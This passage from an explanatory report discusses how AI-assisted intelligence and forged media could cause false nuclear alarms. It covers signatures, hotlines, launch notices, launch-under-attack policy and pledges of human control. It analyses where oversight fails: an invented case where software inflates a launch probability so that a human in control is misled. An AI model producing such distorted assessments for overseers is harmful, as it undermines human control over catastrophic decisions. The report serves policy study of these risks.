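Here *d* is the private key, *n* is a large public number, and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Anyone can use the public key, *e*, to check that

s^e mod n = h

With toy values of *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, a message with a hash of 9 gets the signature 15, because 9⁷ leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 33. The receiver cubes 15, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 9, which matches the hash. If a forger changes the message so that its hash is 10, the calculation still gives 9 and the check fails. The forger would need *d* to sign the new message. The obvious way to find it is to split *n* into its prime factors, which is easy for 33 and very hard for a number with many hundreds of digits.

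A valid signature proves only that someone with the private key signed exactly this message. The message may still be false, the signer may have been coerced, or the key may have been stolen. An old message also keeps its valid signature, so each message needs a date and a serial number to stop anyone from passing it off as new.

If governments routinely signed their leaders' speeches, viewers could have checked the fake Zelensky surrender and the false pledge added to Modi's address. But nobody expects a leaked launch order or a private confession to carry an official signature, so a missing one would not expose these more worrying fakes. Signing would not have exposed the Vahidi quotation either, because the people who repeated it did not check where it came from.

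Signatures could do more to protect true messages. In the earlier invented example, a leader saw an enemy president announce a stand-down but thought the stand-down only 25 per cent likely to be real, because fakes were common. Suppose that signatures prevented forgeries and left only a 1 per cent chance that the enemy government would broadcast a false order itself. After the same broadcast, the leader would be about 91 per cent sure that the stand-down was real.

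Armed forces authenticate launch orders with codes, but public statements have much weaker protection. A technical standard called C2PA lets cameras and editing software attach a signed record of where a picture came from, but many websites remove the record when users upload a file. A signature would matter in a crisis only if the other country's analysts already had the right public key and were in the habit of using it.

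### Asking the other side

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive. The hotline has always carried text rather than voice, because written messages are harder to mistranslate.

During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, the hotline prevented a possible misreading of military movements. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, in what both governments said was a mistake, and the US Navy sent carrier aircraft towards the ship. Soviet naval forces in the Mediterranean could have mistaken this for American intervention against Egypt. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going only to investigate, and Kosygin passed this on to Cairo.

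A denial by hotline is as hard to verify as a public one. Johnson's message was more convincing because Soviet ships could watch where the aircraft went. Hotlines are most useful for sending information that the recipient's own sensors will soon confirm, for example that a bomber is turning back.

Hotlines can break, and officials can fail to use them or refuse to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. After India accidentally launched a missile into Pakistan in 2022, Pakistan complained that India had not promptly used the military hotline between them.

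A hotline would have been most useful against the Mumbai hoax. Pakistan could have called back on a known line and asked whether the minister had made a threat. This check was possible with 2008 technology and would still work against a cloned voice.

#### Notice of launches and faults

Launch notifications prevent some alarms. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia give each other at least 24 hours' notice of launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles, including the launch area and where the missile should land. Such notice would probably have prevented the American Threat Assessment Conference over the Soviet training launch of March 1980. But the notice must reach the early-warning crews, as the Norwegian rocket launch of 1995 showed.

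Advance notice of a missile launch can reduce alarm even in wartime. On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile could carry a nuclear warhead but did not carry one in this attack. The Pentagon said that Russia had notified the United States shortly beforehand through the two countries' nuclear risk reduction centres, and the Kremlin said the notice was sent 30 minutes before launch. Neither government has published how much the notice affected American warning crews. A country could disguise an attack as an announced test, so crews still have to watch where the missile goes.

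An older agreement, from 1971, deals more directly with false signals. It requires each government to notify the other at once if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, when either could create a risk of nuclear war. This requirement would apply to a suspected intrusion into a warning network. But to comply, a government would have to admit, when it most feared an attack, that its warning system might be unreliable.

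#### Sharing warning data

The United States and Russia could also show each other what their sensors detect. They tried this for a few weeks around the new year of 2000, when both worried that computers would mishandle the date. Russian and American officers sat together in Colorado and watched for missile launches. On New Year's Eve, American sensors detected Russia launching short-range missiles in the war in Chechnya, and nobody mistook them for anything larger.

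In June 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to open a permanent joint centre in Moscow. It never opened, first because of disputes over tax and legal liability, and then because relations worsened. Such a centre could have helped in a case like that of 1995, because American satellites could have confirmed a single launch from Norway. It would have been less useful in September 1983, because Soviet officers would have been relying on data from the suspected attacker, which would have reported no launches whether or not it was attacking.

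#### CATALINK

The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed CATALINK, a crisis network that many governments could join. Most hotlines connect two countries, so a crisis involving three may need three separate lines, some of which do not exist. CATALINK would combine a simple device for sending short, authenticated messages with a backup network that can use several kinds of radio link if the internet or telephone system fails. The designers want to publish the hardware and software so that rival governments can inspect them for hidden access.

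The network would be well suited to countering an attempt at catalytic war, because the two governments under suspicion and a third that knew something useful could all exchange messages. It could also have helped expose the 2008 hoax if both countries had agreed to use it to confirm any serious threat. However, leaders could still ignore messages or lie.

No group of nuclear-armed states is known to use CATALINK. The institute still listed it as a project when it published *IST at STRATCOM* in September 2026 (Cortino, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists places the idea at the safe end of a range of ways AI could help direct nuclear forces, with a fully automated launch authority at the other end. However, a more resilient channel can be useful without AI, and leaving AI out would make the equipment easier to inspect.

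#### Which channels still work?

Hotlines leave little public evidence even when they work, and a line that worked last year may go unanswered tomorrow. The table therefore gives dated evidence for the main channels. This evidence makes it likely, but not certain, that some of them will be available in late 2026.

| Countries | Public evidence of working channels | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia | Notice of the Oreshnik launch through the risk reduction centres in November 2024; an agreement to restore high-level military dialogue in February 2026 | New START's data exchanges and inspections have ended |
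| United States and China | Advance notice of a Chinese missile test in September 2024; an agreement in November 2025 to set up military channels for defusing incidents | No standing agreement on missile-launch notices, and a history of unanswered calls |
| India and Pakistan | The call between military operations chiefs that arranged the ceasefire of 10 May 2025 | Their agreement on notice of missile tests covers ballistic missiles but not cruise missiles |

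The Indian–Pakistani line has the best recent record, since the two armies used it to stop a conflict while missile strikes were still under way. The American–Chinese channels are the weakest of the three because China has cut contact to show displeasure. It suspended several military channels in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and restored them more than a year later.

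New START, which capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The 1988 agreement on launch notices did not end with it. But the expiry left no legally binding, verifiable agreement between nuclear-weapon states on the size or deployment of their arsenals, according to a working paper for that year's treaty conference published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Inspections and routine data about missiles help analysts recognise normal activity. Without them, analysts find it harder to dismiss an odd satellite picture, whether it is real or forged.

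### More time before a response

The most direct way to give leaders more time to decide is to stop relying on launch under attack. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), its director, Daryl Kimball, recommends concrete steps away from postures that call for prompt nuclear retaliation. He also wants the major nuclear-armed states to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack.

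A government could change its plans without changing its weapons, so that nobody expected a launch order before the first warheads landed. It could also make the weapons slower to launch. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert, along with 450 Minuteman II missiles that were due for retirement. A 1994 agreement between the United States and Russia to stop aiming missiles at each other did much less, because crews could restore the targets quickly and a false alarm would have left leaders as little time as before.

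#### The case for keeping the option

The United States keeps about 400 missiles in silos whose positions are public. As long as a president can fire them on warning, an attacker has to expect its warheads to hit empty silos. If the president gave up that option, the attacker could hope to destroy most of the missiles on the ground. Supporters of the option argue that giving it up would make a surprise attack more tempting, especially in a crisis.

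They also see a danger in making the weapons slower to launch. If both countries had taken their missiles off alert, each would want to put them back on alert as tension rose, and the first to do so would look as if it were preparing to attack.

Critics reply that an attacker who destroyed every silo would still face American submarines at sea, which could retaliate days later. The attacker also could not be sure that a president would keep a promise to wait, so some of the deterrent effect would survive a change of plans. The danger of a race back to alert is a good argument against removing warheads from missiles, but a weak one against a change of plans, which leaves the missiles as they are.

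The two sides are comparing probabilities that nobody has measured. If a mistaken launch and a deliberate attack would be equally bad, the option is worth keeping only if it prevents more attacks than it causes mistaken launches. Barrett and colleagues' median estimate for mistaken launches by either country is 0.9 per cent a year, so the option would have to prevent about one deliberate attack a century. In the version where leaders never believe a warning out of the blue, the median is 0.3 per cent, and preventing one attack in about 330 years would be enough. Both estimates cover launches by either country, so the rate for American launches alone would be lower.

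For the United States, even the lower requirement looks hard to meet, because launch under attack matters only against an enemy that would accept retaliation from submarines alone but not from submarines and silos together. Countries with few submarines have a stronger case for keeping the option. The Federation of American Scientists warns that AI could help an attacker find weapons that used to be hidden, which might push such countries to fire before they lost them. In 2013 the American government told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack in its plans, while keeping the ability to do it.

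Ending reliance on early launch would have made all of the documented false alarms less dangerous, though it would not have prevented any of them. A leader who plans to wait can let radar, or the absence of explosions, show whether an alert is real before making a decision.

#### No alert on one AI output

Military commanders could forbid raising an alert on the basis of a single AI output. Anyone who wanted to convene a higher-level conference or move weapons because of an AI system's score, summary or report would first need other evidence that had not passed through that system. Strategic Air Command adopted a similar rule for NORAD's data after June 1980.

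Counting outputs is difficult because several programs may analyse the same satellite pass. Each report would therefore need a record of the data behind it. The rule would also slow the response to a real attack, which could matter if the only early evidence came from one source. Commanders could limit the effect of this delay by letting a single output trigger protective steps that an enemy would not see, such as calling staff to their posts.

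This measure is the most likely to have changed the Chinese ship case, because it would have required another source before American forces prepared to board. In the Arms Control Association article, Kimball suggests the related step of holding technical talks about automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A firebreak is easier to build for actions that software carries out than for actions that a person takes based on bad information.

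### Promises of human control

Most of governments' diplomatic effort on AI and nuclear weapons has gone into promises to keep people in control of the weapons. The main texts word this promise differently, in ways that matter.

| Text | Central words | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Statement by the United States and China, 16 November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The information behind the decision, and any way to check compliance |
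| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" | Who decides whether AI has compromised them, and what happens then |
| Policy of France and the United Kingdom | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | How much involvement is enough |
| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, 1 December 2025 | "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems | What control and oversight mean, and any legal duty to comply |

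President Biden made the statement with Xi Jinping about two months before leaving office. It is a political commitment with no procedure for checking compliance. Messmer suggests extending it to all nuclear-armed states or, if that is too ambitious, asking each leader to make a similar declaration alone.

Section 1638 is an American law that states policy but sets no penalty. It names three safeguards that AI should not weaken: the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". The second would cover a forged launch order sent to a missile crew, but none of the three covers a false intelligence report sent to the president.

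#### The vote at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) has the strongest wording. It "demands" human control over command systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies promising that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons, and to voluntarily tell other countries how they are carrying out those policies.

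The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Six voted against: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. China, India and Pakistan abstained. The other three votes against came from Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

Their reasons varied, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. Russia thought the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the matter among themselves before the Assembly did. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command, and China gave a similar reason. Pakistan said the resolution did not cover risks outside command systems or differences in how countries manage and disclose them.

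The objection about benefits has some basis. The resolution mentions that AI could help to verify disarmament, but not that it could catch a faulty sensor or reduce false alarms. Still, the text bans neither use, and Britain and France had already accepted human involvement in much of what it covers. RSIS's explanation is that the nuclear-weapon states wanted to avoid expectations about how they should behave, which even a resolution without legal force can create.

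#### What happened in 2026

There were more appeals than commitments in 2026. UN News' *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* (2026) reported that the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, ended in May after four weeks without an agreed declaration. In July, a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts appealed from Rome against the reckless use of AI in nuclear operations.

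In November, Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said his country was leading an initiative to ensure that humans always take part in decisions to use weapons of mass destruction (Luna, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*, 2026). On 4 December, at a conference that the nuclear powers did not attend, the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep the weapons under human control (Periódico Zócalo, *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*, 2026).

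None of these four events produced a new pledge from a nuclear-armed state. The American command responsible for nuclear forces has been using more AI. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quotes its commander as saying in March that AI was now "integral" to its mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data. That would be compatible with the promise to China, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

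### How a human in charge can still be misled

In the invented case of the burning pipeline, software turned a 4.5 per cent chance of a missile launch into 99.8 per cent. If the president had resolved to fire only when more than 99 per cent sure of an attack, and accepted the software's figure, she could ask sensible questions, hear that two sources agree and still give the order. Officers would then authenticate it, and crews would launch the missiles.

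A human controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons, as the American–Chinese statement requires. People carried out every step of the launch, as section 1638 envisages, and no system initiated it autonomously. Even the French and British wording might not rule out this case, since an officer helped prepare the briefing. The mistake happened earlier, at a stage these promises barely address.

The resolution's preamble raises this problem, citing automation bias, misleading outputs and "induced distortions in decision-making environments". But the operative paragraphs, which say what states should do, ask for human control and oversight without setting any standard for the information those humans receive. The Nuclear Threat Initiative makes the same criticism of the wider debate. It is unclear what meaningful control would be if leaders depend on AI assessments, or if AI has shortened the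 time for decisions so much that they need its help to keep up.

The promises are still worth having because they rule out a machine that launches on a warning and keep a person in the system who, like Petrov, could judge the warning to be false. But Petrov and the American officers of 1979 and 1980 had reasons of their own to doubt the display. A person with only one screen and no way to check what it shows has the same authority but is much less likely to catch an error.

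A stronger pledge would therefore cover the evidence behind a decision as well as the authority to make it. It could require briefings to show which reports share a source and which sensors have detected nothing, and at least one route for sensor data that bypasses the AI. The European Leadership Network, a security policy group, has proposed official talks on retaining human control alongside unofficial expert talks on practical ways to assure it. The expert talks would be the natural place to work out these details.

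Checking compliance would be difficult. A government could let inspectors watch an officer turn a launch key, but showing them how it assembles a president's warning briefing could teach an adversary how to fake one.
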